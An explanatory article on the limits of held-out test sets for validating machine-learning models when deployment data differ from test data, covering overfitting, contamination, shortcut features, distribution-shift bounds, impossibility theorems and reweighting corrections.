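# Whether a held-out test set can validate a model whose deployment data differ from the test data

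## What a held-out test set measures

Developers train a machine-learning model on training data, a set of cases that each have an input (a photograph, a patient record, an email) and a label that gives the right answer. The training procedure adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels. Developers usually reserve other labelled cases as a held-out test set. After training, they count how often the model gets these cases right.

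*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the present form of held-out testing to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, needed a way to judge whether the work it funded was making progress. DARPA chose narrow problems with public data and scored every entry on data the entrants had not seen. Machine-learning researchers still compare most new methods this way, and similar contests now exist in medicine, meteorology and sociology.

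A test score measures how well a model performs on cases that resemble the test cases. Users may apply the model to different cases, such as patients at another hospital or emails written two years later. How well the score predicts performance on those cases is a separate question that requires a few definitions.

### Test error and risk

Call the model f, an input x and its label y. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how bad a prediction is. In the simplest version a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. The test error is the average loss over the n cases in the test set:

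test error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

With a loss of 0 or 1, this is just the share of test cases that the model gets wrong.

That number describes n particular cases. To say anything about other cases, statisticians treat the n cases as draws from a probability distribution, here called P, the test distribution. The risk of the model on P is its expected loss on a new draw:

R(f; P) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where (X, Y) comes from P

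Nobody can compute the risk R(f; P) directly, because nobody has the whole of P, so the test error is used to estimate it. The loss on each test case has expected value R(f; P), and so does the average of those losses, which makes the test error an unbiased estimate. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) notes that this holds for a test set of any size. Estimates from small test sets vary more, but they are not systematically too high or too low.

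Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together are sufficient for the argument to hold. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The cases must be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same distribution. There must also be enough cases, and how many depends on the claim. For a loss of 0 or 1, the typical chance error of the estimate is √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the risk and n is the number of test cases. A model that errs on 10% of cases will typically have a test error within about 1 percentage point of 10% on 1,000 test cases, and within about 3 points on 100. Small samples are common. Eve and colleagues found that more than half of the most heavily used fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository, hold fewer than 1,000 cases in total.

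P is the process that produced the test cases, including every step of collection and cleaning, not the world at large. For example, ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that dominated computer vision in the 2010s. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, its makers took images from web search engines, had at least ten paid online workers label each one, and threw out duplicates and images on which the workers disagreed. The P behind an ImageNet score therefore includes only pictures that a search engine returned and whose labels the workers agreed on, while photos taken with a phone camera haven't been filtered this way.

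Developers with little data often use k-fold cross-validation instead of a single test set. They split the data into k parts, train a model on all parts but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. The final score is the average over these k models, not the score of any one of them. This procedure makes better use of the data, but all k parts come from the same pool, so it includes no cases from outside P.

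### Three meanings of overfitting

People use the word "overfitting" for three different faults, and a held-out test set is a reliable guard against only one of them.

In the textbook sense, overfitting means fitting chance patterns in the training sample that will not recur, as a flexible model can do. In linear regression, the effect can be calculated exactly. If the true relation is linear and a regression with 30 inputs and an intercept is fitted to 100 cases, its average squared error on those cases will be only about 53% of its error on new outcomes for the same inputs. A held-out set reveals this overfitting because the chance patterns in the training cases do not carry over to it.

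A model can also overfit to a test set that is reused. Suppose someone writes 1,000 programs that guess yes or no at random and runs them all on the same 100 test cases. The best of them will probably score around 66%, although its accuracy on new cases is 50%. It was chosen by its test score, so it is no longer independent of the test data. Developers do a milder version of this whenever they adjust a model, check its test score and adjust it again. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) demonstrates the problem with an analyst who uses a held-out set to check which attributes correlate with the label, builds a classifier from them, and then scores the classifier on the same set. Neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap (repeated resampling of the data) fixes this, because the same cases are still used both to choose the attributes and to score the classifier.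 The safe remedy had been to collect a new test set each time. The paper proposes a "reusable holdout" that limits what the analyst learns from each check. To study how far reuse has inflated real scores, researchers have rebuilt well-known test sets.

Contamination also breaks the independence condition, even if nobody has looked at the test set. It means that test cases, or close copies of them, are already in the training data. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) describes how this happens in forecasting. Developers train large general-purpose models on public repositories, and benchmark makers later draw test sets from the same repositories, so it is hard to tell whether a good score reflects forecasting ability or recall. Private test sets and date cutoffs help for a while, but once a benchmark is public, later training data can include it.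 The paper recommends instead altering the test series at the moment of evaluation, in ways no model has seen in training.

A new, uncontaminated test set from P deals with both reuse and contamination. It does nothing about overfitting to the data source.

Every collection of data has quirks that are often easy to learn. In 2011 the computer-vision researchers Torralba and Efros proposed checking for them by pooling images from several datasets and training a model to name the dataset each image came from. If the datasets were neutral samples of the same visual world, the model should do little better than chance. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeats the check on three large modern collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A neural network named the right source for 84.7% of held-out images, where guessing would give about 33%. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) reports that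 other researchers have since run the same check on 15 public collections of brain scans and on text.

This shows that a model can learn the quirks, but not that a model trained for some other task relies on them. The danger arises when a quirk correlates with the label. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied classifiers that detect malicious instructions to language models. Many public datasets in this field are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier can get the label right by recognising the source. The classifiers scored nearly perfectly in k-fold cross-validation and on held-out cases from familiar sources, but did clearly worse on sources left out of training.

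A random split cannot reveal this fault. Suppose a clinic photographs suspicious moles, and its staff tend to put a ruler in the frame when a mole worries them. In the clinic's archive, 90% of the malignant moles and 10% of the harmless ones have a ruler beside them. If a developer splits the archive at random, the link between ruler and malignancy will be the same in the training and test parts, apart from chance. A model that classifies moles only by whether a ruler is present will be right on about 90% of the cases in each part, so the developer will see no gap between the two scores to raise suspicion.

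The 90% is a sound estimate of the model's risk on P, which includes the clinic's habit with rulers. A test set ten times as large would give the same figure with a narrower margin of error. At another clinic, where staff put a ruler in every photograph, the same model would call every mole malignant. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature, like the ruler, that predicts the label in the collected data but not in deployment. To find a shortcut like this, an evaluator needs either cases from outside the archive or some knowledge of how the staff took the pictures.

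### How deployment data can differ from test data

The deployment distribution, Q, is the process that produces the cases a model is used on. Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. Researchers classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes and which part stays the same.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, a phone app that names garden birds may have been tested on sharp daytime pictures, while its users mostly photograph birds at dusk. The correct name for a given picture hasn't changed, but a larger share of the pictures are hard to identify.

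Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs, while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. For example, if a symptom checker for flu is tested in January and used in July, far fewer of its users will have flu, but those who do will cough as much as flu patients did in January.

Concept shift is a change in the relationship between inputs and their correct labels. For example, an email saying that a parcel is waiting may nearly always be genuine until fraudsters copy the wording, and then the correct label for the same text changes.

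These definitions overlap. Suppose that 80% of people with flu have a cough and 10% of everyone else does. If 30% of the people who consult the symptom checker have flu, a cough makes flu about 77% likely. If only 3% have it, the same cough makes flu about 20% likely. The right answer for a given input has changed, but this is still label shift because the frequency of symptoms under each label has not. Real deployments can mix all three kinds of shift. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) lists demographic change, adaptation to policy and changes in measurement practice among the causes, and any of these can change both the inputs and their relationship to the labels.

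### Naming the population and the conditions of use

The claim "this model is 94% accurate" is incomplete without a specified distribution, because accuracy depends on both the model and the data. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* adds that specifying a distribution is not enough, since future use may not follow it. Someone must also explain which population the test represents and why that population is the right one for the intended use. This is hard to do for an open-ended chatbot, and the paper concludes that a benchmark average cannot serve as a guarantee for a particular use if nobody can justify the connection. The average still describes performance on the benchmark, which may be enough to compare two models.

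In automated driving, a system's "operational design domain" is the set of conditions in which it is meant to operate, including the places, weather, road types and traffic. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that this domain should be part of the safety claim, not a caveat added afterwards. A good record on dry suburban roads supports a claim about those conditions, but extending the claim to snow takes more evidence.

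Their account of California's public reports shows why test results need a stated domain to be comparable. Companies that tested automated cars there had to report the miles driven and the number of disengagements, which are the times the automated system gave up control or a human driver took over. These figures were a poor basis for ranking the companies, though readers were tempted to use them that way. The companies chose different routes, vehicles and testing strategies, so each rate reflected the driving conditions as well as the system. Dividing by mileage did not correct for this, because a mile tests a system differently in different domains.

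In an invented example, a classifier is right on 95% of common cases and 50% of unusual ones.

| | Share of common cases | Share of unusual cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 98% | 2% | 94.1% |
| Deployment | 60% | 40% | 77% |

The test accuracy is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 50% = 94.1%, and the deployment accuracy is 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 50% = 77%. The error rate rises from 5.9% to 23%, nearly four times as high, even though the model's accuracy on each kind of case is unchanged. This can happen even when the test cases are independent, plentiful and free of contamination, in which case 94.1% is the right accuracy for the mix of cases that the test set represents.

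The overall score also doesn't show whether a change in the mix of cases will raise or lower accuracy. A second invented classifier, right on 94% of common cases and 99% of unusual ones, also scores 94.1% on this test but reaches 96% in deployment. To tell the two classifiers apart, an evaluator has to record which test cases are unusual and score them separately. Anyone who also knows the deployment mix can then reweight the two rates and calculate the first classifier's 77% before release. In a test set of 1,000 cases, however, the rate for unusual cases would be based on only about 20 of them.

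## What can be proved about deployment from test data alone

The test error estimates a model's risk on P, the test distribution, and statisticians can prove how close the estimate is likely to be without knowing how the model works. Extending this guarantee to Q, the deployment distribution, requires further assumptions that test data alone cannot confirm.

### How close the test error is to the risk on P

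The standard result is an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states it for sums of independent variables that stay within known limits. For the average loss of a fixed model over n test cases, where each loss lies between 0 and 1, it becomes:

Pr(|test error − R(f; P)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

The right-hand side caps the probability that the test error misses the risk by t or more. Setting it to 0.05 and solving for t gives a margin that holds with 95% confidence:

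t = √(ln 40 / 2n)

The margin is about 1.4 percentage points with 10,000 test cases, 4.3 with 1,000, and 13.6 with 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

These margins are wider than the typical chance errors in the previous section, partly because they hold for any risk and any size of test set. However, they depend on the cap on the loss. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that far more trials are necessary if the harm from one failure can outweigh the benefit of millions of successes.

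The result also requires that the cases be independent draws from P and that nobody chose the model by its score on them, both conditions from the previous section.

The margin is wider when the cases are not independent. Suppose the 10,000 cases are photographs of 500 patients, 20 of each, and the model is either right about all of a patient's photographs or wrong about all of them. The test set then holds only 500 independent results, and the margin grows to 6.1 points.

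Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far the test error is likely to be from its expected value. If half the test cases come from one hospital and half from another, the expected value is the risk on an equal mixture of the two hospitals' cases. It equals the risk on the deployment distribution Q only if the test cases represent Q.

Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes how machine-learning competitions make it hard to keep a model independent of the test set, because teams can submit models repeatedly and see each one's score on the same held-out data. If the developers fix a list of k models before anyone sees a score, they can correct for testing several models by multiplying the right-hand side of the inequality by k. On 100 test cases, the best of the previous section's 1,000 guessing programs scored about 16 points above its true accuracy. That is outside the 13.6-point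 margin for a single model but within the 23-point margin that covers all 1,000 programs at once. This correction isn't enough if developers design each new model after seeing the last one's score, because the list of models then depends on the test cases.

### Bounding the change in risk by the distance between P and Q

A guarantee about Q needs some measure of how much Q differs from P. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event:

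TV(P, Q) = max over all events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common.

The bound on risk follows almost directly. With a loss of 0 or 1, "the model gets this case wrong" is an event. Its probability is R(f; P) under P and R(f; Q) under Q. No event's probability can differ by more than the total variation distance, so:

|R(f; Q) − R(f; P)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

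The same bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1, because the expected loss is the average, over thresholds s from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds s. Each of those probabilities differs between P and Q by at most TV(P, Q), so their average does too.

In the previous section's invented example, unusual cases make up 2% of the test distribution and 40% of the deployment distribution. If nothing else changes, the total variation distance is 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38. The classifier's error on P is 5.9%, so the upper bound on its deployment error is 43.9%. Its actual deployment error is 23%, a rise of about 17 points.

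The 38-point bound is loose here because it allows for a model that is always right on common cases and always wrong on unusual ones. This classifier errs on 5% of common cases and 50% of unusual ones, so its error rises by 0.38 × (50% − 5%) = 17.1 points. The other classifier in that example has the same bound, but it does better on unusual cases than on common ones, so its error falls by 1.9 points.

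The bound is often useless when each record contains many entries. Suppose a patient record has 200 independent yes/no entries, and each is "yes" for 50% of patients under P and 55% under Q. The distance is 0.05 for one entry, but about 0.52 for the whole record and about 0.89 for a record with 1,000 such entries. Small differences accumulate until one can usually tell from the full record which distribution it came from. But if the model and the correct label both depend only on the same entry, and the labelling rule stays the same, the risk can change by at most 5 percentage points. If two hospitals' scanners stamp different logos on their images, the distance is 1, and the bound allows any error rate, even for a model that ignores the logo.

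*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives two reasons for looking beyond total variation. Total variation counts differences that cannot affect the classifiers under study, and nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions. The paper's version of the bound is looser still, because it uses twice the total variation distance between the input distributions and adds a separate term for changes in the labelling rule.

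### Two worlds with the same test data

Total variation gives a guarantee only if we already know how far apart P and Q are. Without that knowledge, no method can rule out a large error in a region the test never sampled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhilin Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, proves this for procedures that learn a model from data. The same argument applies to estimating the risk of a finished model.

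Suppose a model sorts pictures from a road camera into "clear" and "blocked". Its developers tested it only on daytime pictures, but 20% of the pictures it classifies in use are taken at night. Let A be the set of night pictures, so P(A) = 0 and Q(A) = 0.2. The model misclassifies 5% of daytime pictures, both in the test and in use.

1. In the friendly world, the correct label for every night picture is the one the model gives.
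2. In the hostile world, the correct label for every night picture is the opposite of the one the model gives.
3. Daytime pictures and their labels are the same in both worlds. The test set contains only daytime pictures, so any given test set is equally probable in either world.
4. A procedure that uses only the test data must therefore return the same answer in both worlds. If it makes random choices, it returns each possible answer with the same probability in both.
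5. The deployment risk is 0.8 × 5% = 4% in the friendly world and 4% + 20% = 24% in the hostile one.

Any single estimate must be wrong by at least 10 points in one of the two worlds. A procedure that certifies an error below 10% in the world where that is true will also certify it in the world where it is false. This applies to averages, confidence intervals, cross-validation and the judgment of an expert who has only the test results, no matter how many more daytime pictures are added to the test set.

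Unlabelled night pictures would not help the evaluator distinguish the two worlds either, because the pictures are the same in both. They would show that night pictures make up 20% of deployment, so the evaluator could at least bound the risk between 4% and 24%. To narrow that range, the evaluator needs labels for some night pictures, or a reason from outside the data to expect a particular result.

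The argument also holds when P(A) is small but not zero. If one case in 10,000 under P came from A, a test set of 1,000 cases would contain none of them about 90% of the time. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), the training data in many high-dimensional problems typically do not cover the deployment data. A record with 100 yes/no entries can take about 10³⁰ forms, so most records a model receives in deployment may have no exact match in the test set.

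### A bound that uses unlabelled deployment data

Developers often have plenty of inputs from deployment before they have any labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues studied how useful those inputs are. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the email of existing users and then given to a new user. The new user's email differs from everyone else's, but people largely agree on what counts as spam.

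Their bound concerns a class H of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of inputs. For every classifier h in the class:

R(h; Q) ≤ R(h; P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The term R(h; P) is the risk on the test distribution, which a held-out test set estimates.

The term d(P, Q) measures how much the inputs differ in ways that affect classifiers in H. Any two classifiers h and h′ in H disagree at some rate under P and at some rate under Q, and ½ d(P, Q) is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs. The distance doesn't depend on labels, so an evaluator can estimate it by training a classifier to tell test inputs from deployment inputs. If the two are hard to tell apart, the distance is small. Unlike total variation, it is unaffected by the scanner's logo if no classifier in H uses the logo.

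A guarantee from finite samples also needs a correction for chance. The correction grows with the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers with nine inputs and an intercept have a VC dimension of 10. For them, the correction at 95% confidence is about 57 percentage points with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, and about 7 points with a million from each.

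The term λ is the smallest total error that any one classifier in H can achieve on the two distributions together:

λ = min over h in H of [R(h; P) + R(h; Q)]

The proof shows where this term comes from. Let h* be the classifier that achieves the minimum.

1. If h is wrong on a deployment case, then either h* is wrong on it too or the two disagree. So R(h; Q) is at most R(h*; Q) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree under Q.
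2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement under P plus ½ d(P, Q), by the definition of d.
3. When h and h* disagree on a test case, at least one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement under P is at most R(h; P) + R(h*; P).
4. Adding these together gives R(h; P) + ½ d(P, Q) + R(h*; P) + R(h*; Q), and the last two terms are λ.

Nobody can estimate λ without labels from deployment, because it includes the error of h* on Q. Suppose the previous section's emails about a waiting parcel make up 30% of messages in both the test and deployment, but are genuine in the test and fraudulent in deployment. The inputs haven't changed, so d(P, Q) is 0. But any classifier that uses only the text must misclassify each of those messages in either the test or deployment, so λ is at least 30%. Nobody could detect this from the test data or from unlabelled deployment emails.

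Choosing a different class does not avoid the problem. A larger class can only lower λ, since it may contain a classifier that predicts well on both distributions. But it also contains more pairs of classifiers, so d can only rise. If H contains every possible classifier, ½ d(P, Q) is the total variation distance between the two input distributions. In the example with common and unusual cases, ½ d(P, Q) reaches 0.38 as soon as the class contains two classifiers that disagree on exactly the unusual cases.

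Developers can also try to shrink d directly by training a neural network to represent test inputs and deployment inputs in the same way. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, by Han Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, gives a counterexample in which this training shrinks d and the classifier has low error on the training distribution but does not perform well in deployment. For instance, a network might reduce each email to a number that has the same distribution for old and new users, even though high numbers mean spam for old users and genuine mail for new ones.

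### The impossibility theorems

The presence of λ and d in one bound doesn't prove that every bound needs them. A cleverer method might do without. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, ruled this out for methods that have any number of labelled cases from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, but no labels from Q. They considered three conditions:

- The distance d(P, Q) is small.
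- The joint error λ is small.
- The shift is a covariate shift, so the relation of label to input is the same under P and Q.

The first two conditions together are enough for successful learning, but covariate shift combined with only one of the others is not. The theorems show that, for either such pair and any learning method and sample sizes, there is a problem that meets both conditions but on which the method has at least a 50% chance of producing a classifier with an error of 50% or more.

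The assumption that the relation between input and label stays the same can be weaker than it sounds, as a simplified version of their construction shows. In it, 2,000 points lie along a line, alternating between deployment points and test points. Every test point has the label 0, and every deployment point has the label 1. H contains the threshold classifiers, which predict 1 to the left of some position and 0 from there on.

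No point has two different labels, so this counts as covariate shift. Any stretch of the line contains almost equal shares of the test points and the deployment points, so ½ d(P, Q) is 0.001. But a classifier that always predicts 0 is right on every test point and wrong on every deployment point. The best threshold for both distributions together has a total error of λ = 0.999. The bound therefore allows a deployment error of 0 + 0.001 + 0.999 = 1, which equals the classifier's actual deployment error.

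If the deployment points had the label 0 instead, the labelled test data and the unlabelled deployment data would be unchanged, but the classifier would be perfect. These two cases are the friendly and hostile worlds again, except that nearly every deployment point now has test points on both sides.

The theorems are about learning a classifier, but they also limit evaluation. If an evaluator could reliably estimate the deployment risk of every classifier in H without deployment labels, a developer could solve the learning problem by picking the classifier with the lowest estimate. The theorems show that the learning problem can't be solved in general, so no method can reliably produce these estimates in general either.

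The covariate shift assumption is more useful when the same inputs recur in both samples, because a label from the test then also applies in deployment. That requires a limited range of possible inputs or a great deal of data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) proved that even under strong additional assumptions, the amount of data needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found settings in which most of that data can be unlabelled deployment inputs, which are often easy to collect.

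### The objection that real shifts are not adversarial

The counterexamples in these proofs look contrived. Nobody expects the correct label of every night picture to be the opposite of what the model predicts, and real labels rarely alternate from one point to the next. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues accept that transferring a model to new data often works in practice, and they see finding assumptions that explain these successes as the open problem. They want assumptions that an expert in the field can judge, that are mathematically precise, and that are strong enough to support a guarantee. In their view, very few of the assumptions then in use met all three requirements.

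The objection is reasonable, but "not adversarial" needs a precise definition before it can be used to bound the difference in risk. One common definition is that the model behaves similarly on similar cases. Suppose its chance of error changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and deployment cases can be paired with test cases at an average distance of D. The risks on P and Q then differ by at most L × D. This assumption rules out the alternating points, but the bound requires a value for L. Daytime pictures can show how quickly errors increase as the light fades in the afternoon, but using that rate for night requires assuming that it still holds after dark.

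Another possibility is that deployment changes only the mix of cases. For this situation, Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, describe what an evaluator needs to estimate deployment risk before release. The relation between label and input must stay the same, no kind of input may be more common in deployment than in the original data by more than a fixed factor C, and the evaluator must have unlabelled inputs from deployment. They add a further condition for data in which past decisions determined who received a label, as when test results exist only for patients whom doctors sent for a test. The evaluator can then reweight the labelled cases to match deployment. They acknowledge that observable data cannot be used to test directly whether the relation between label and input stays the same.

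Even if these assumptions hold, a limit on C alone may guarantee very little. Since no kind of case becomes more than C times as common, the deployment risk is at most C times the risk on P. In the example with common and unusual cases, C is 0.40/0.02 = 20, so the bound is 20 × 5.9% = 118%, which rules nothing out. The evaluator needs to know which cases became more common and how the model does on them.

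Calling a shift "covariate shift" does not make the assumption behind the term true. Zhilin Zhao calls such labels "diagnostic language, not guarantees". He also describes a newer approach that lets a learning procedure reject deployment inputs if they look too different from the training data. This is safer than always giving an answer, but a check on inputs alone cannot detect the change in the parcel emails, because their meaning changed while their wording stayed the same.

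Large errors can also arise without an adversary. If a clinic routinely included a ruler in every photograph, the mole classifier that relied on rulers would label every mole there malignant. If only 10% of the moles were malignant, its accuracy would be 10%. The objection fails outright for spam and fraud, because people deliberately look for messages that the model gets wrong.

The objection does justify using evidence from elsewhere. For example, models that are more accurate on old data are often more accurate on new data too, although researchers have seen this pattern only in the shifts they have studied, and it might not hold for the next one. For the road camera, the developers may have night results from a similar camera, on which the model's error was between 5% and 40%. If they assume that the model's night error on the new camera is in the same range, its overall error will be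 between 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 5% = 5% and 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. That is much narrower than the range of 4% to 24%, but only because of the other camera's results and the assumption that the two cameras are alike.

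## Correcting a test score with data from deployment

An evaluator who has some data from deployment can often correct a test score. The method depends on whether the data are the frequencies of different kinds of case, unlabelled inputs, or labelled cases. Labelled cases usually cost the most to collect, but correcting the score with them requires the fewest assumptions.

### Reweighting the test cases

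Suppose the evaluator knows how common each kind of input is in the test distribution P and in the deployment distribution Q. The deployment risk is the loss on each possible case, multiplied by the probability of that case under Q and added up:

R(f; Q) = Σ Q(x, y) × ℓ(f(x), y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x, y) doesn't change the sum, but it turns it into an average over P:

R(f; Q) = Σ P(x, y) × [Q(x, y) / P(x, y)] × ℓ(f(x), y)

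The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight, which is how many times as common a case is in deployment as in the test set. To estimate the deployment risk, the evaluator multiplies the loss on each test case by its weight and averages the results. Ulichney and Coston cite Shimodaira's 2000 paper as a classical treatment of this method.

The formula still contains the frequency of labels in deployment, which the evaluator doesn't know. But Q(x, y) is the probability of the input, Q(x), times the probability of the label given that input, Q(y | x). If the probability of the label given the input is the same in the test and in deployment, it cancels and the weight is Q(x)/P(x).

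Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) state two conditions for reweighting in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The relation between input and label must stay the same, and every input that occurs in deployment must have some chance of appearing in the test set. The road camera from the previous section fails the second condition because its test set has no night pictures to weight more heavily.

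In the example with common and unusual cases, a test set of 1,000 cases would look like this:

| | Test cases | Weight | Cases after weighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 980 | 0.60/0.98 ≈ 0.61 | 600 | 95% |
| Unusual | 20 | 0.40/0.02 = 20 | 400 | 50% |

The corrected accuracy is 77%, which matches the deployment accuracy. However, 20 cases account for 40% of the weight in the corrected score, so if the model had got one more of them right, the corrected accuracy would have been 79%.

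Statisticians describe this loss of precision with the effective sample size, the number of unweighted cases that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,000²/8,367, or about 120. This is slightly too high, because the formula assumes that losses vary equally in both groups, and this model's losses vary more on unusual cases. The typical chance error is about 4.5 percentage points after weighting, compared with 0.7 for the original score. If the developers can choose which cases to label, they should label more of the unusual ones. With 500 of each kind, the chance error after weighting would be about 1.1 points.

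Precision falls much further when each input has many entries and the evaluator weights by all of them. The previous section described patient records with 200 yes/no entries, each "yes" for 50% of patients in the test and 55% in deployment. A test set of 1,000 of these records has an effective sample size of about 137. With 1,000 entries per record, it would take about 21 million test records to match the precision of 1,000 unweighted ones. If the evaluator knows that both the model and the correct label depend on only one entry, the evaluator can weight by that entry alone. The weights are then 0.9 and 1.1, and the effective sample size is about 990.

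Evaluators who don't know the input frequencies can estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs. They pool equal numbers of test and deployment inputs and train a second classifier to predict which source each input came from. If this classifier gives an input a probability g of coming from deployment, the input's weight is g/(1 − g). An unusual case in the pool has a probability of 0.40/0.42, or about 95%, of coming from deployment, which gives a weight of 20 again. Small errors in g change the weight a lot when g is close to 1, so an estimate of 97% instead of 95% would give a weight of 32.

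### Choosing the right kind of shift

Under label shift, the evaluator weights each test case by its label instead of its input. In January, 30% of the people who use the flu symptom checker have flu, and in July 3% do. Each January case with flu should therefore get a weight of 0.03/0.30, or 0.1, and each January case without flu a weight of 0.97/0.70, or about 1.39.

The evaluator can work out the 3% without testing anyone in July. Suppose 80% of people with flu and 10% of everyone else have a cough. If p is the share of July users with flu, the share with a cough is 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p). If 12.1% of July users report a cough, p must be 3%.

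This calculation assumes label shift. The 12.1% is also compatible with covariate shift, in which fewer people with coughs use the app but a cough is as strong a sign of flu as before. Suppose the checker reports flu whenever someone has a cough. About 80% of its July flu reports will be wrong under label shift, but only about 23% under covariate shift. Its overall error rate happens to be close to 10% either way. Garg and colleagues prove a similar result for inputs drawn from two overlapping bell curves. A method that estimates the error correctly under one kind of shift gets it wrong under the other, and it is impossible to tell from the unlabelled inputs which kind has occurred.

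Faults in data processing can also mislead an evaluator. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which users of a music-streaming service will stop renewing their subscriptions. They simulated a fall in recorded activity in two ways, first by making less active users more common, and second by having a failed database operation set the recorded activity of a random half of the users to zero. They compared the model's estimated and actual F1 scores. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's warnings that are correct with the share of departing users it identifies.

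When less active users became more common, the reweighted estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. After the database failure, reweighting did worse than assuming no change, with an error of 0.16 compared with 0.09. In the original data, users recorded as having zero activity were inactive and likely to leave. After the failure, many active users were also recorded as having zero activity, so the relationship between the recorded inputs and the label had changed even though the users had not.

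Leest and colleagues also tested optimal transport, a method that assumes the recorded inputs have changed while the outcomes have stayed the same. Its error was 0.05 after the database failure but 0.41 when the mix of users changed. They conclude that evaluators need information about the data pipeline, such as a record of which database operations failed, to know which correction to use.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled inputs

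Other methods use the model's own outputs on deployment inputs. Most classifiers attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each prediction. A classifier is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8, and likewise at every other level. The average confidence of a calibrated classifier on a batch of inputs equals its expected accuracy on that batch.

Modern neural networks are often overconfident, so this average tends to be too high. Developers can adjust the confidences to fit labelled test data, but Garg and colleagues point out that a model calibrated on one distribution is generally not calibrated on another.

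Average thresholded confidence, a method from Garg and colleagues, uses a model's confidence scores to estimate its error rate in deployment. Suppose a model is wrong on 59 of 1,000 test cases. The evaluator finds the confidence level that 59 test cases fall below, such as 0.62. If 230 of 1,000 deployment inputs fall below 0.62, the estimated deployment error is 23%. The low-confidence cases need not be the ones the model gets wrong, as long as the number of low-confidence cases keeps matching the number of errors. In experiments on image and text datasets, Garg and colleagues found the method two to four times as accurate as earlier ones.

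The accuracy of these corrections depends on the data. *ALSA* (2025) compared several methods on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two newer test sets for a well-known image-recognition task. Estimates from thresholded confidence were off by an average of 1.27 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 4.59 on CIFAR-10.2, while estimates from average confidence were off by 4.82 and 7.97. One version of the paper's proposed method was off by only 0.61 points on CIFAR-10.2, but by 5.09 points on artificially corrupted images, where thresholded confidence was off by 2.28. An evaluator without deployment labels cannot be sure which method will do best on the next shift.

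Overall accuracy can also hide poor results on a rare class. If 10% of moles are malignant, a model that classifies every mole as harmless is 90% accurate. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, note that models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They adjust the confidences separately for each class, so they can estimate measures such as the share of malignant moles that a model detects. They tested this on six tasks with 6,572 test settings, mostly to study changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner. It reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks.

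Another approach is to compare two models' predictions on the same deployment inputs. Whenever they disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error is at least half their rate of disagreement. For example, if they disagree on 20% of inputs, their average error is at least 10%. Agreement does not put an upper limit on the error, though, because both models can make the same mistakes. If a clinic includes a ruler in every photograph, two mole classifiers that both learned to treat a ruler as a sign of malignancy will agree that every mole is malignant.

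*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) makes the related criticism that methods based on confidence or agreement take all their evidence from the model under evaluation. That evidence becomes less reliable as the shift biases the model's predictions. The paper adds predictions from a large general-purpose model as a second source of evidence, which should help if the two models make different mistakes.

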